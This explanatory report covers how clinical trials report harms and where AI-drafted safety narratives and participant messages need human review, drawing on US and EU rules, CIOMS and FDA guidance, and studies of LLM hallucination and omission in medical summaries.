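# Human review of AI-drafted safety reports and participant messages in clinical trials

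## Safety messages in a clinical trial and where AI drafts them

A clinical trial tests a treatment on volunteers, usually by giving it to some of them and a placebo or an older treatment to the rest. The company or institution responsible for the trial is called the sponsor. At each hospital or clinic taking part, called a site, one doctor known as the investigator is responsible for the participants. Part of the trial's purpose is to find harms that weren't known when it began, but one investigator rarely sees enough cases to find them alone. If a single participant at a site in Leeds and another at a site in Ohio develop liver damage, neither investigator has much reason for alarm until someone compares the two cases.

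The people who run a clinical trial often write to each other about harm. Sites report illnesses to the sponsor, which passes the worrying ones to regulators and warns the other sites. Participants sometimes need to be told to stop taking a tablet. This work is part of pharmacovigilance, the collection, assessment and prevention of harms from medicines. Much of it involves turning medical records into prose against a deadline, and large language models (programs that generate text, such as those behind ChatGPT) can produce such prose in seconds. Whether a person should read the result before it goes out depends a good deal on the type of message.

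### One hospital admission, from the site to the other participants

Suppose a woman in a trial of a new arthritis drug turns yellow in her sixth week, and a hospital near her home admits her with hepatic necrosis, the death of liver tissue. Her husband phones the trial site.

The site now has an adverse event, which is any unwanted medical occurrence in a participant, such as a broken ankle, whether or not the treatment caused it. It is also a serious adverse event, a legal category that includes events leading to hospital admission. eCFR's *IND safety reporting* lists the US criteria: death, immediate danger of death, a new or prolonged hospital stay, lasting or significant incapacity, and birth defects. The eCFR is the online edition of US federal regulations, and an IND is the application under which a sponsor tests a new drug in people. Doctors can use medical judgement to add other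 important events, such as convulsions that did not lead to admission. Serious is not the same as severe, so a severe migraine at home may not qualify, while an admission for a fairly mild complaint does.

The investigator sends the sponsor a report that identifies the participant by a trial number and sets out when she took the drug and at what dose, what happened to her, and whether the drug may be responsible. The early version usually lacks detail because the hospital has not yet released its records. The sponsor's safety staff write back with questions, such as whether anyone has tested her for viral hepatitis and whether she was taking paracetamol.

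The sponsor must then decide whether there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused the event, which under the US rule requires some evidence of a causal link. A single case can be enough if the event is uncommon and strongly associated with drugs, such as liver injury, one of the rule's examples. The sponsor must also decide whether the event was expected by checking the investigator's brochure, which summarizes what researchers know about the drug. If the brochure lists only raised liver enzymes or hepatitis, hepatic necrosis is unexpected because it is more severe. An event is also unexpected if the brochure links it to the drug's class but not to this particular drug.

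A suspected unexpected serious adverse reaction (SUSAR) is an event that is serious, unexpected and possibly caused by the treatment. The sponsor must report it to the regulator, which in the US is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), within a fixed number of days. This is called an expedited report. The US rule also requires the sponsor to identify its earlier reports of similar reactions and analyse the new one in light of them, which even a perfect summary of this woman's records would not do.

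The same report goes to every investigator to whom the sponsor supplies the drug, as a warning to check their own participants. An investigator might repeat liver tests, for example, or re-examine a man who complained of itching last week. The ethics committee, which approved the trial and its communications with participants, should also hear about the event. According to WCG, a company that serves clinical trials, FDA's position is that the events in these reports count as "unanticipated problems", which US rules require people to report to the committee.

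Many large trials also have a data monitoring committee, a panel of independent experts who watch the accumulating results. It typically receives tables comparing how often events such as liver injuries occur on the drug and on placebo. Some harms show up only in these comparisons. In a heart failure trial, for example, some people will be hospitalized with heart failure whatever they take, so under the US rule the sponsor reports such events as suspected reactions only when a comparison of groups shows more of them among people on the drug. After reviewing the results, the committee recommends continuing, changing, pausing or stopping the trial.

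The other participants are told last, and they often hear nothing about a single case. If the finding changes the assessment of risk, the sponsor revises the trial's plan and consent form, the ethics committee reviews the new wording, and site staff ask participants whether they still want to take part. Under the US rule, findings from another study or an animal experiment that suggest a significant risk ordinarily lead to such revisions. In an emergency, the sponsor or investigator can take an urgent safety measure first, such as telling all participants to stop the drug immediately, and seek the usual approval afterwards.

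An FDA reviewer who finds a narrative confusing can ask for more information, but a participant who gets a confusing text message about her tablets may act on it without asking.

### What a case report contains

The regulator receives a case report (in full, an individual case safety report), which is a structured record of one person's suspected reaction. It has coded fields for details such as dates, doses and diagnoses, and a prose account called the narrative. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH E2D(R1) Guideline on post-approval safety data* (2025), which took effect in March 2026, describes case reports in detail. FDA's *E2D(R1) Postapproval Safety Data* (2026) is the American edition. ICH is the body in which regulators and drug companies agree common standards. The guideline covers medicines already on sale, but it grew out of an older ICH guideline for trials, and the two largely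 share their basic terms. Three regulatory agencies endorsed the older guideline in October 1994, as FDA recorded at the time.

A valid case report needs at least four things:

- an identifiable patient
- an identifiable reporter, meaning the person who supplied the facts
- a suspect product
- an adverse event or reaction (the guideline also admits a few other observations, such as an overdose).

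A patient counts as "identifiable" if the report gives an age, a sex or a set of initials, but a phrase such as "a few patients experienced" is not enough. The reporter may stay anonymous, provided that the company knows a real person gave the account. Because these requirements are easy to meet, a single false detail in a draft, such as an age that the caller never gave, can make a rumour count as a valid report.

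The narrative should stand alone as what the guideline calls a "medical story": who the patient was, her history and other illnesses, the treatment, the course of the event, the laboratory values with their normal ranges, and the outcome. It should follow the order in which things happened to the patient, which is seldom the order in which the sponsor learned of them. In the liver case, the husband's call came first, the hospital's letter came three weeks later, and a note from her family doctor came last. The note mentioned paracetamol, which she had started taking before any of this happened. The writer has to arrange the information from these documents by date without adding their own inferences, and use terms that agree with the coded fields.

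### How a model turns records into a draft

Working groups at the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS) have written guidance on drug safety since the 1980s. CIOMS's *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025) describes a drug company's pilot with OpenAI's GPT-4. Software first put the source documents into a uniform format and removed personal identifiers. The model then received the text and a template listing the information to extract, with hints about where in the document to find it. More software matched the answers to the permitted values of the safety database. The reviewer received a copy of the source with the extracted terms highlighted. The pilot only filled in database fields. To get a narrative as well, an operator would add an instruction to write up the case in date order from the same material.

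The model writes one fragment of text at a time. At each step it calculates which fragments are likely to come next, given the instruction, the records and its own sentence so far, and the software picks one. These likelihoods depend on the text developers used to train the model. The model writes fluent medical English because its training text contains so much of it, so fluency is poor evidence that a sentence is accurate. The procedure doesn't compare the finished sentence with the patient's chart unless somebody builds a separate check.

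One result is that the model may invent facts, which is usually called hallucination. Suppose the hospital's letter never mentions whether the woman stopped the arthritis drug. In case histories, the patient very often stops the drug at this point and recovers, so the model may write that here too. This would do real damage, because recovery after stopping a drug is standard evidence that the drug was to blame. CIOMS warns that hallucinated output can be coherent and convincing enough to deceive the person checking it.

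Omission is harder to notice. A draft that leaves out the paracetamol still reads well, and a reviewer will find the gap only by checking the records or knowing what to ask. The layout of the source alone can cause errors. In *Large Language Model-Enabled Adverse Event Identification in Scientific Publications*, Glaser, Raghu and colleagues had a commercial model summarise full-text medical papers and traced its errors to complicated tables. Laboratory results in a trial also tend to come in tables.

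Output also varies from run to run because the software commonly chooses among likely fragments partly at random. The same records can yield two different drafts, one with the paracetamol and one without. Small changes to the instruction can also change the draft. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026), a review of 83 studies, lists this sensitivity to wording among the recurring limitations. One good draft is therefore weak evidence about the next, and a test result applies only to the model and instruction tested. The review also found that, in studies of clinical notes, models were better at identifying drugs and events than at judging whether one caused the other, and the decision to classify an event as a SUSAR depends on that judgement.

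### Composing a message and sending it

"Automated message" can mean that software wrote the words or that software sent them, and people often run the two together.

A fixed message is wording approved in advance and sent unchanged when a rule is triggered. For example, participants in a trial might fill in a questionnaire on their phones each evening. If a participant ticks "yellow eyes", the screen immediately tells her to stop the study tablets and call her site. No one at the site has seen her answer yet, but a person wrote the message months earlier and the ethics committee has read it. A fixed message can still fail if the rule does not trigger when it should or the phone number is out of date.

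A generated draft is text that a language model composes for one case. The model may write the woman's narrative unattended overnight, but the narrative then waits in a queue until a safety physician opens it, rather than being sent automatically. A sponsor could also remove the queue, so that the model writes a new message for this participant and the software delivers it immediately. She would then be the first person to read it.

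Some systems fall between fixed messages and AI-drafted ones. A fixed message may have blanks for a dose or a date, which a database can fill in wrongly. In other systems, a model reads what a participant has typed and selects one of ten approved replies. The ethics committee has approved the wording of each reply, but not the model's choice among them. Sending a reassuring reply to someone who needed the emergency reply could do as much harm as sending a badly written one.

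### In the loop, on the loop, in command

CIOMS describes human oversight with three terms from the European Commission's ethics guidelines on AI, and one trial can have all three kinds. In a human-in-the-loop system, a person can intervene in every decision the system makes, as when a safety physician has to release each narrative. In a human-on-the-loop system, people have a say in the design and then monitor the system while it acts by itself. For example, software might send routine acknowledgements to sites while a quality team reads a sample every Friday. Human-in-command means that people have authority over the whole arrangement, including its wider social and legal effects. They decide when and how to use the system, and they can override it or choose not to use it at all. A sponsor exercises this authority by ruling that no model will write to participants about suicidal thoughts.

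CIOMS acknowledges that sources use these terms differently, and usage varies even within the CIOMS report. The glossary defines the terms as above, but the executive summary also describes a machine as on-the-loop if it returns a result for a human to check. By that definition, a physician who approves a finished narrative is on the loop. The glossary's definitions seem more useful for safety messages because they depend on whether a message can be sent before a person has acted on it.

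But neither version addresses whether the reviewer reads the drafts. The glossary defines being in the loop as a capability, so a physician with two hundred drafts to release in a morning meets the definition even if she reads none of them. CIOMS itself says that human review does not guarantee accurate output.

### What AI already drafts

Most of the AI in routine use in drug safety does not draft text. The CIOMS report lists software that finds duplicate reports, which some organisations have run since the 2010s, software that codes the names of medicines, and software that sorts incoming cases by priority. Much of the rest was still at the experimental or pilot stage when the report was published. Actual use could be well ahead of the published record, because drug companies may rely largely on vendors' products that have not been publicly described.

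In the GPT-4 pilot, a proof of concept, four experienced professionals processed cases either by hand or with fields that the model had already filled in. The company estimated that the pre-filled fields saved 39% of the time, about 20 minutes a case. The model extracted about 69 items per case on average, of which two or three needed correcting. People checked every item, so the saving did not come from dropping review. The 39% is a rough figure because only four people took part and the company chose the cases.

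Glaser and colleagues, who work at the drug company GSK, tried a model on an earlier stage of the work, searching published papers for reportable harms. It screened and summarised 89 articles that a specialist had already assessed. This took 30 minutes, compared with an estimated 890 minutes for a person. That comparison omits the time people would spend on the later review for which the summaries were meant. The team hopes that reviewers will eventually not have to look at every paper. CIOMS's *Working Group XIV*, which published the CIOMS report on 4 December 2025, warns on its web page that automation pursued only for efficiency and money could lose the system's particular strength, the information that lets experts judge cause in an individual case.

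The wider research is also experimental. Kim and colleagues searched the literature up to March 2026 and found mostly retrospective studies, benchmark tests and proofs of concept. The largest group, 26 of the 83 studies, dealt with finding drug harms in clinical notes. Kim and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports supervised use of AI on specific tasks.

Writing messages is a small part of this activity. The early uses of generative AI that CIOMS lists include summarizing case narratives, drafting follow-up letters to the people who reported a case (the sponsor's questions about hepatitis and paracetamol would be an example), and putting a regulator's communications to patients into plainer language. The list does not include writing to trial participants about their own safety.

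## What laws and official guidance require a person to decide

The main US and EU rules on reporting harm in clinical trials do not expressly require a person to approve an AI-drafted safety message before it goes out, and neither does the CIOMS report. The US rule on sponsors' reports took its present form in 2010 and the EU regulation dates from 2014, so neither would be expected to mention language models. Both rules give duties to the sponsor and the investigator and largely let them decide how to produce the text.

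A sponsor therefore has to infer from those duties where the law requires a person to decide. The inference is fairly strong for some judgements, such as an EU investigator's opinion on what caused an event, and weaker for others. Newer guidance deals with AI directly, but it does not bind a sponsor the way a regulation does.

### Reporting deadlines

In the US, two sections of the Code of Federal Regulations set the main deadlines. Section 312.32 (eCFR, as of 16 July 2026) covers reports from the sponsor, and section 312.64 (reproduced in FindLaw's *Investigator reports*) covers reports from the investigator. In the EU, *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014), the law on trials of medicines, contains both sets of duties. All of these texts are binding.

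| Message | US (sections 312.32 and 312.64) | EU (Regulation 536/2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator tells the sponsor of a serious adverse event | Immediately, with no limit in hours | Without undue delay and within 24 hours of learning of it, unless the trial's protocol exempts the event |
| Sponsor reports a fatal or life-threatening SUSAR | Within 7 calendar days of first receiving the information | Within 7 days of becoming aware of it |
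| Sponsor reports any other SUSAR | Within 15 calendar days of determining that it qualifies | Within 15 days of becoming aware of it |
| Sponsor sends new information on a reported case | As soon as the information is available | Within 15 days, if the information is significant |
| Sponsor gives notice of an urgent safety measure | No limit in these two sections | Within 7 days of taking the measure |
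| Sponsor gives notice that it has halted the trial for safety | No limit in these two sections | Within 15 days of the halt |

The recipients differ too. The US 15-day report goes to FDA and all the investigators, while the seven-day notice goes to FDA. An EU sponsor files SUSARs in a database that the European Medicines Agency (EMA) runs, and sends notices of halts and urgent measures to the member states through a separate portal. According to *(Serious) adverse events and SUSARs*, a page from CCMO, the Dutch authority for medical research, the sponsor lists other serious events in a table in its annual safety report rather than sending them to the authorities one by one.

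If the woman with liver damage is in an EU trial and her husband phones the site on a Monday morning, the investigator has until Tuesday morning to tell the sponsor. Under Annex III of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014*, the sponsor's deadline is counted from when it receives the minimum information for a report. If her life is not in danger, the sponsor has 15 days from then. If she dies, it has seven days from learning that the reaction was fatal. When the hospital's letter with her test results arrives three weeks after the phone call, a new 15-day period starts for the sponsor to send a follow-up.

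The regulation also lets the sponsor send an incomplete report first if it could not otherwise report on time. For a fatal or life-threatening reaction, the completed version is due within another eight days. If nobody yet knows whether the woman stopped taking the arthritis drug, the sponsor can leave that out and still meet its deadline, so it gains nothing by using a draft with a made-up answer.

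Under the US regulation, the 15-day limit runs from the day the sponsor determines that the event qualifies, but FDA's web page *IND application reporting safety reports* counts from the sponsor's initial receipt of the information. If the sponsor takes six days to decide whether the liver damage is a SUSAR, it has 15 days left under the regulation and nine under the web page. The regulation is the binding text, and WCG Clinical also counts from the determination in its account of the two guidance documents on safety reporting that FDA finalised in December 2025. A cautious sponsor might still plan for the earlier date. It has little choice if its trial also runs in the EU, where the time limit does not depend on when the sponsor makes its determination.

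A week is long enough to read one narrative, so the deadlines alone are a poor reason to send a single report unread. They could become a reason when many cases arrive together, or when a draft has sat unopened for five of the seven days. The investigator's first report allows less time for review because it has to leave the site immediately or within a day, while the facts are still coming in. But that report is usually short, and the sender has often just spoken to the family or the hospital.

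### Who judges seriousness, cause and expectedness

The rules give the three judgements behind a SUSAR to different people, and they are less exacting about qualifications than one might expect.

In the US, an event is serious if either the investigator or the sponsor considers that it meets one of the legal criteria, so neither can downgrade an event the other considers serious. If the investigator believes that a participant's allergic reaction put him in immediate danger of death and the sponsor's safety staff disagree, the event still counts as life-threatening. The same should hold if the sponsor's software classifies the reaction as non-serious, though the investigator's view could be missed if nobody reviews the reports classified that way. For important medical events outside the standard list, section 312.32 calls for "appropriate medical judgment" but does not require a doctor to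 exercise it.

Under the EU regulation, the investigator makes the first decision, because the investigator must recognise a serious event and report it. Article 49 requires the investigator to be a doctor or to belong to a profession that the country concerned accepts for the role because of its scientific knowledge and experience in patient care.

US and EU rules both call for the investigator's opinion on causation. US investigators must include it in their report, and the sponsor then makes its own assessment. Annex III of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* sets stricter rules for how the sponsor handles that opinion. If the sponsor receives no opinion, it must consult the investigator and encourage them to give one. The sponsor may not downgrade the investigator's opinion, and if it disagrees, it must send both opinions with the report.

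This rule comes closer than any other reporting rule to requiring a human judgement in the report itself, because an EU investigator is a person with a clinical profession and the opinion has to be the investigator's own. An AI draft can weaken that opinion without anyone at the sponsor deciding to downgrade it. For example, the investigator might write that the drug probably caused the liver damage, and the model might summarise this as "a causal role cannot be excluded". A reviewer will catch the change only by comparing the draft with the investigator's own words.

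The sponsor decides whether an event was expected, but must consider the investigator's view if the investigator offers one. EU sponsors set out in advance which reactions count as expected, in a list known as the reference safety information.

Software may be able to do much of the comparison between an event and a list, but the result can depend on medical detail. Under the US rule, cerebral vasculitis (inflamed blood vessels in the brain) is unexpected if the investigator's brochure lists only cerebral vascular accidents (strokes), because it is a more specific diagnosis. Annex III requires sponsors to judge whether an event is expected by what doctors have already observed with the active substance, not by what its pharmacology would predict. A model may therefore be wrong to classify liver damage as expected because of how the drug works.

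EU sponsors must also use the version of the list that was in force when the reaction occurred. A model given only the latest brochure could class the woman's hepatic necrosis as expected because of a line that the sponsor added after she fell ill. The sponsor would then send no expedited report, and a reviewer would have no draft to correct.

Neither section 312.32 nor the EU's reporting articles require a doctor to make the sponsor's own judgements. Article 49 generally requires other people involved in conducting a trial to be suitably qualified by education, training and experience, which arguably covers a sponsor's safety staff. But the sponsor is usually a company, whose determinations are whatever its procedures produce, so one could argue that a sponsor that lets software classify its cases has still made a determination.

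However, the US rule also requires the sponsor to review all safety information promptly, investigate it, and analyse each new reaction in light of earlier ones. It is hard to see how a company could show that it had done this if no one there had considered the case. The better reading therefore seems to be that a person must consider each case, though this is an inference from general duties. The sponsor is responsible for the report on either reading, because neither regulation lets it pass that responsibility to a tool.

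Another EU rule restricts who may see drafts that reveal a participant's treatment. In many trials, neither the participants nor the investigators know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. When an event may be a SUSAR, the sponsor finds out which treatment that one participant had and includes it in the report to the authorities. Annex III requires the sponsor to keep this information from investigators, from the staff who monitor the trial, and from those who will analyse its results. Only people who need it for safety reporting or evaluation may have it.

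This affects a sponsor that uses a model to draft both the report to the authorities and the warning to investigators from the same record. The report should state which treatment the woman took, but the warning should not, even if the statement is accurate. A reviewer who checks only whether each sentence is true would therefore miss a warning that wrongly reveals the treatment.

### Medical decisions about participants

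A message to a participant, unlike a report to a regulator, may change what happens to that person next. Article 28 of *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* makes a qualified doctor or, where appropriate, a dentist responsible for the medical care that participants receive, though it sets no separate requirement for messages. Telling a participant to stop a drug, or that her symptom can wait until Thursday's visit, seems to be medical care in the ordinary sense. If so, a doctor or dentist is responsible for that advice, even if AI drafted it.

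A doctor can be responsible for care without approving every message. Doctors are commonly responsible for care that nurses give under standing instructions, and a fixed message that a doctor approved months earlier might satisfy Article 28 in the same way. It is harder to argue that a generated draft nobody has read would satisfy it, because no doctor has decided anything about its content. This is probably the best legal argument for human approval of messages to participants, but it depends on treating the message as care, which the article does not explicitly do.

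Article 47 also requires sponsors and investigators to take appropriate account of ICH's guidelines on good clinical practice. The current version, E6(R3), gives a qualified physician or, where appropriate, a dentist or other qualified professional overall responsibility for medical decisions made on participants' behalf, but allows other qualified health professionals to carry out those decisions. It also calls for sponsors to validate computerised systems in proportion to the risk. The guideline is not itself a regulation, but an EU sponsor that ignored it would have trouble showing that it had complied with Article 47.

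Before anyone joins an EU trial, a qualified member of the investigating team normally has to interview them, and the regulation requires a check that the person has understood the information. The interviewer also signs the consent form. Some low-risk trials that assign whole groups of people to a treatment can use a simpler consent procedure.

The EU legislature required human contact where it thought it necessary, but included no such requirement for warnings to people already in a trial. One could read the omission as permission to automate these warnings, but it seems at least as likely that nobody in 2014 was considering warnings written without a human author.

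Article 54 requires the sponsor and the investigator to take urgent safety measures if an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk. The sponsor must then notify the member states. The article assigns the decision to the sponsor and the investigator but does not specify how an instruction should reach participants.

If the sponsor halts the trial because the balance of benefit and risk has changed, Article 38 requires it to give its reasons, specify follow-up measures and get authorisation to restart the trial. *Reporting requirements for ongoing clinical trials after approval*, a page from Norway's medicines agency (DMP), adds that the sponsor should submit a notice ending recruitment along with the notice of the halt. Under Article 53, the sponsor has 15 days to report unexpected events that affect the balance of benefit and risk but are not SUSARs.

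A language model could draft any of these notices. Unlike a laboratory result, however, the reasons for halting a trial come only from the people who decided to halt it. If they have not written those reasons down, any reasons in the model's draft will be guesses, and they can easily sound plausible. For example, a draft about a halted arthritis trial could cite liver safety. Someone who took part in the decision is the obvious person to check the notice.

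Article 56 of the regulation also requires sponsors and investigators to record and handle all trial information so that it can be accurately reported, interpreted and verified. For an AI-drafted message, this suggests keeping the draft, the final version and the approver's name, although the article does not list these records. Without the draft, an inspector could not tell whether the reviewer had changed anything.

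### The CIOMS recommendations

The CIOMS report directly addresses AI in drug safety, but it is advisory. In *CIOMS Working Group XIV Upcoming report on AI in pharmacovigilance*, Durand (2025) presented the draft as a broad framework of best practices, not a detailed technical guide. Durand works at EMA, and the working group also included people from other regulators, drug companies and universities. About 46 organisations sent more than 1,000 comments on the draft. This broad input gives the report some standing as a consensus, but its authors alone are responsible for its views, so a regulator's participation does not make those views the regulator's policy.

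The report's main recommendation is that human oversight should be proportionate to risk. An organisation judges this risk by considering the type of AI, how its output is used, how likely errors are, how easily people can detect them and how much harm they could do. For example, a program that misses some duplicate reports in a very large database has little effect on patients. Late detection of a very serious harm from a widely used medicine is rare but could affect a great many people.

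CIOMS lists clinical trial cases as an example of a high-risk context, alongside novel substances and emergency public health use. It also advises particular caution with generative models, so both warnings apply to an AI-drafted SUSAR narrative.

The CIOMS report's default position is that some human oversight is always necessary. If no person takes part in or monitors a drug safety process, the organisation should justify this with a risk assessment and put safeguards in place. CIOMS also asks organisations to document the assessment, their test results and their plans for oversight.

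The default is weaker than it may sound, because a person on the loop is enough to meet it. A sponsor would not have to justify a lack of oversight if software sent narratives automatically and staff checked only a sample each Friday. But if Monday's narrative wrongly described the woman as recovered, the regulator would have the error for four days before anyone at the sponsor could find it, and Friday's sample might not include that narrative.

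A stronger recommendation applies if the system performs worse than people, if cases are complex or ambiguous, or if the risks are unacceptably high. The organisation must then consider one or more manual steps, "with a human fully in control of the final output". Many SUSARs are complex or ambiguous almost by definition, since the sponsor is reporting a suspicion about something it did not expect. For these cases, the guidance comes close to recommending that a person approve each report, although a sponsor that considered a manual step and decided against it would still have followed the wording.

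CIOMS expects the amount of checking to change with the system's performance. An organisation might begin with people reviewing a high percentage of the output, then reduce the number or depth of checks if the system performs well on measures chosen in advance. It should add checks again when something goes wrong. In the report's example, an algorithm misses signs of seriousness in some cases, and staff review every case it has classed as non-serious until they understand and fix the fault.

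This approach suits a company that processes thousands of cases a month better than it suits a single trial. Suppose a trial produces 30 SUSARs in a year and the reviewer finds no important fault in any of the 30 drafts. At 95% confidence, the true fault rate could still be nearly one in ten. Pooling drafts from several trials would help if the cases are similar and the sponsor hasn't changed the model in the meantime. CIOMS advises extra checks for each modification, so earlier results would only partly count for a new version of the model.

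CIOMS also wants organisations to include AI components in their business continuity plans, especially where they support critical work. If the drafting tool fails on the sixth day of a seven-day deadline, someone has to write the narrative without it. In the same report, CIOMS expects automation to leave the drug safety workforce smaller and less experienced. Together, these points suggest that a sponsor should keep some staff in practice at writing narratives, even if the tool normally writes them well.

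All of this applies more clearly to case reports than to messages for participants. According to Durand, the CIOMS report covers collecting, organising, analysing and communicating case reports from any source. The working group was not writing mainly about messages to participants, but a sponsor could reasonably apply its principles to a text message that tells a participant to stop her tablets, since the possible harm is more immediate than with a case report.

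### FDA's draft framework for model risk

In January 2025 FDA published draft guidance on AI models whose output supports regulatory decisions about the safety, effectiveness or quality of medicines. The guidance would not bind sponsors even in final form, but it offers a more structured way to think about risk. As CIOMS describes it, the user first defines the question the model will help answer. The user then defines the model's context of use, which is what the model will do and what other information people will use alongside it. The third step is to assess the model's risk.

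That risk combines model influence, which is how much the model's output contributes compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could cause. The user rates them separately, and the overall risk rises with either.

In the liver case, the decision consequence is high because an error that hides the drug's role could leave other participants taking it. The model's influence depends on how the sponsor works. It is fairly low if a safety physician reads the hospital's records, forms her own view and uses the model's draft only to save typing. It stays high if she has only the draft, even if she signs every report, because she has no independent evidence to check it against. Human review should therefore lower the risk rating only when the reviewer has such evidence. FDA's draft framework does not state this about drafting tools, but it seems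 to follow from how the framework defines influence.

The draft guidance may not cover such tools at all. It excludes AI used only to make operations more efficient, such as in writing a regulatory submission, provided that the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. Using a model to correct the grammar of an annual report would probably be excluded. But a sponsor would be unwise to rely on the exclusion when a model writes the account of a life-threatening reaction, because that could well affect patient safety.

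A 2024 EMA reflection paper, which CIOMS also summarises, makes a related distinction. It classes uses of AI that affect patient safety as "high patient risk" and those that substantially affect a regulator's decision as "high regulatory impact". A message telling a participant whether to continue treatment seems to belong in the first category, while a SUSAR narrative could belong in both.

### The EU AI Act

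The EU's AI Act of 2024, which is binding law, requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Its four categories range from minimal risk to prohibited practices. Providers and users of high-risk systems must also meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and cybersecurity.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, and can disregard or override their output. It also mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It does not generally require a person to approve each output before it takes effect. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reported that an amending law had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

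It is unclear whether a drafting tool counts as high-risk. CIOMS gives AI-based medical software and systems for recruiting staff as examples of high-risk systems, and advises organisations to assess each drug safety system case by case, with legal advice where appropriate. A tool that arranges a narrative by date for a physician to edit does not closely resemble either example. A tool that reads a participant's description of her symptoms and tells her whether to take tonight's tablet is much closer to medical software, so the sponsor would have more reason to expect the high-risk duties to apply.

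## Tests of AI-drafted safety reports

CIOMS wants the amount of human checking to depend partly on how often a system makes mistakes. Few published studies measure how often AI systems make mistakes when drafting safety reports. Only six of the 83 studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed dealt with documentation support, guardrails (automatic checks on a model's input or output) and similar infrastructure for drug safety. Most existing tests used published papers, hospital notes or reports about marketed medicines, not the records that a trial site sends to a sponsor.

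### Drafting the narrative

Cytel, which sells services to drug developers, ran a test close to the task of writing a narrative. In *Leveraging Generative AI for Efficient Patient Safety Narrative Drafting*, Cossio and Pazos gave 30 published case reports to Google's Gemini. The reports described patients who had adverse events on semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and obesity. The prompts specified what to extract and supplied a template based on the ICH guideline for clinical study reports, which present a trial's full results. The template had four parts: patient and study details, medical history, the adverse event, and laboratory and diagnostic results. Scorers gave each part three marks from 1 to 10, and the overall average was 7.5. The model took about ten seconds per case.

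Cytel's *Enhancing Pharmacovigilance* (2026), an article on the company's website, reports more of the scores. Identification of the adverse event and relevance of the key findings both scored 9.8, the context of disease and treatment 9.4, and the extraction of earlier medicines 9.0. Patient and study details scored lowest, with 7.0 for completeness of the basic facts about the patient and 6.4 for clarity about the patient's treatment group and the dates they took the drug.

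Those dates matter more than their place among the patient details suggests. If a draft doesn't make clear whether the woman in the arthritis trial took her first tablet before or after her skin turned yellow, nobody can judge from it whether the drug caused her liver damage. A near-perfect score for naming the damage does not make up for that. The source material may explain some of the gaps, though. Published case reports mostly describe patients in ordinary care, who don't belong to a study group, and Cytel attributes the gaps to inconsistencies in the reports.

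The marks are also hard to reconcile with the overall average of 7.5. There should be twelve marks, three for each of four parts. The six in Cytel's two accounts average 8.6, so the other six would have to average about 6.4. Unless Cytel weighted the marks in a way it did not explain, about half of the results were as poor as the one for dates, which was supposedly the weakest.

Published case reports are much easier to work from than trial records. A doctor has already read the chart, picked out the facts that matter, put them in order and settled most of the contradictions. The title often names both the drug and the reaction, so a score of 9.8 for identifying the event is less impressive. The reports in Cytel's test averaged 1,025 words, and some of them may have been in Gemini's training data. For the woman with liver damage, a model would receive several documents written by different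 people, and two of them might give different dates for when she fell ill.

Both authors work at Cytel, and the company describes the scorers only as "clinical documentation experts". People who know which result their employer would like can score generously in borderline cases, and a scale from 1 to 10 leaves room for that, though the marks may still be right. Scores from an outsider who did not know whether a person or a model had written each narrative would be more convincing. Cytel compares the ten seconds with the "several hours" that manual drafting typically takes, rather than timing people on the same 30 cases. Most importantly, an average of 7.5 does not show how many of the 30 narratives would have misled a reader.

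A test by FDA and the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton had less favorable results. They presented it in 2024 as *Summarizing FAERS Narratives with Generative AI*. FAERS is FDA's database of reports about suspected harm from medicines. The team took 26 case summaries that people had written for FDA's reviews of allergic reactions and tried to reproduce them with four small models. It trained one model further on about a million FAERS narratives and on medical papers, and gave the other three an instruction with one worked example.

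The team scored the results with two common measures of similarity to the human summary. ROUGE counts shared words and phrases, while BERTScore compares meaning and so penalizes paraphrase less. In one narrative, a 60-year-old man's throat closed half an hour after an injection of tirzepatide, another diabetes drug. He went to the emergency department, but Gemma 2B, a small Google model, wrote that the hospital had admitted him. Its summary still got a BERTScore of 0.94 out of 1.

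Admission to hospital is a legal criterion of seriousness, but a visit to the emergency department is not. The drug company had already classed this man's reaction as serious on other grounds, so the error would not have changed the classification. In a case with no other grounds, the same error would lead to a non-serious event being classed as serious, and the opposite error would hide a serious event.

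FDA's team found that all four models could omit or misrepresent important parts of the story. The models were small even for 2024, and a current one would probably do better. But a more capable model would not fix the scoring method, which gave high marks to a summary with an invented hospital stay.

### Invention and omission in hospital notes

Emergency medicine provides better evidence of how often models invent or omit information. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) chose 100 visits at random from University of California, San Francisco records. They told GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 to summarise the doctor's note from each visit without adding anything that was not in it. Two trainee emergency doctors independently checked every summary, and a senior doctor helped settle disagreements.

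| Share of summaries with | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A statement that the note contradicts | 10% | 36% |
| An invented detail | 42% | 64% |
| A relevant omission | 47% | 50% |
| None of these errors | 33% | 10% |

The newer model contradicted the notes far less often than the older one, but it left things out almost as often. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but later models might also make fewer plain mistakes while continuing to omit information. The source material was also orderly, since each summary came from a single note of about 800 words and the team had excluded very long notes and those without the usual sections.

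GPT-4 omitted physical examination findings most often, followed by scans, treatment and symptoms. In one case it left out a concern that the patient had overdosed on Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol. That could be the most important fact in a report of liver damage.

Some of the contradictions reversed a finding. GPT-4 wrote that an eye-movement examination used in patients with dizziness was positive when the note recorded it as negative, and that a pelvic scan was negative when it was not.

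The most common invented details replaced words that had been blacked out of the notes to protect patients' privacy. Companies also remove identifying details before they give case records to a model, as in the GPT-4 pilot that CIOMS describes, so a drafting tool for trials could fill similar gaps with invented details.

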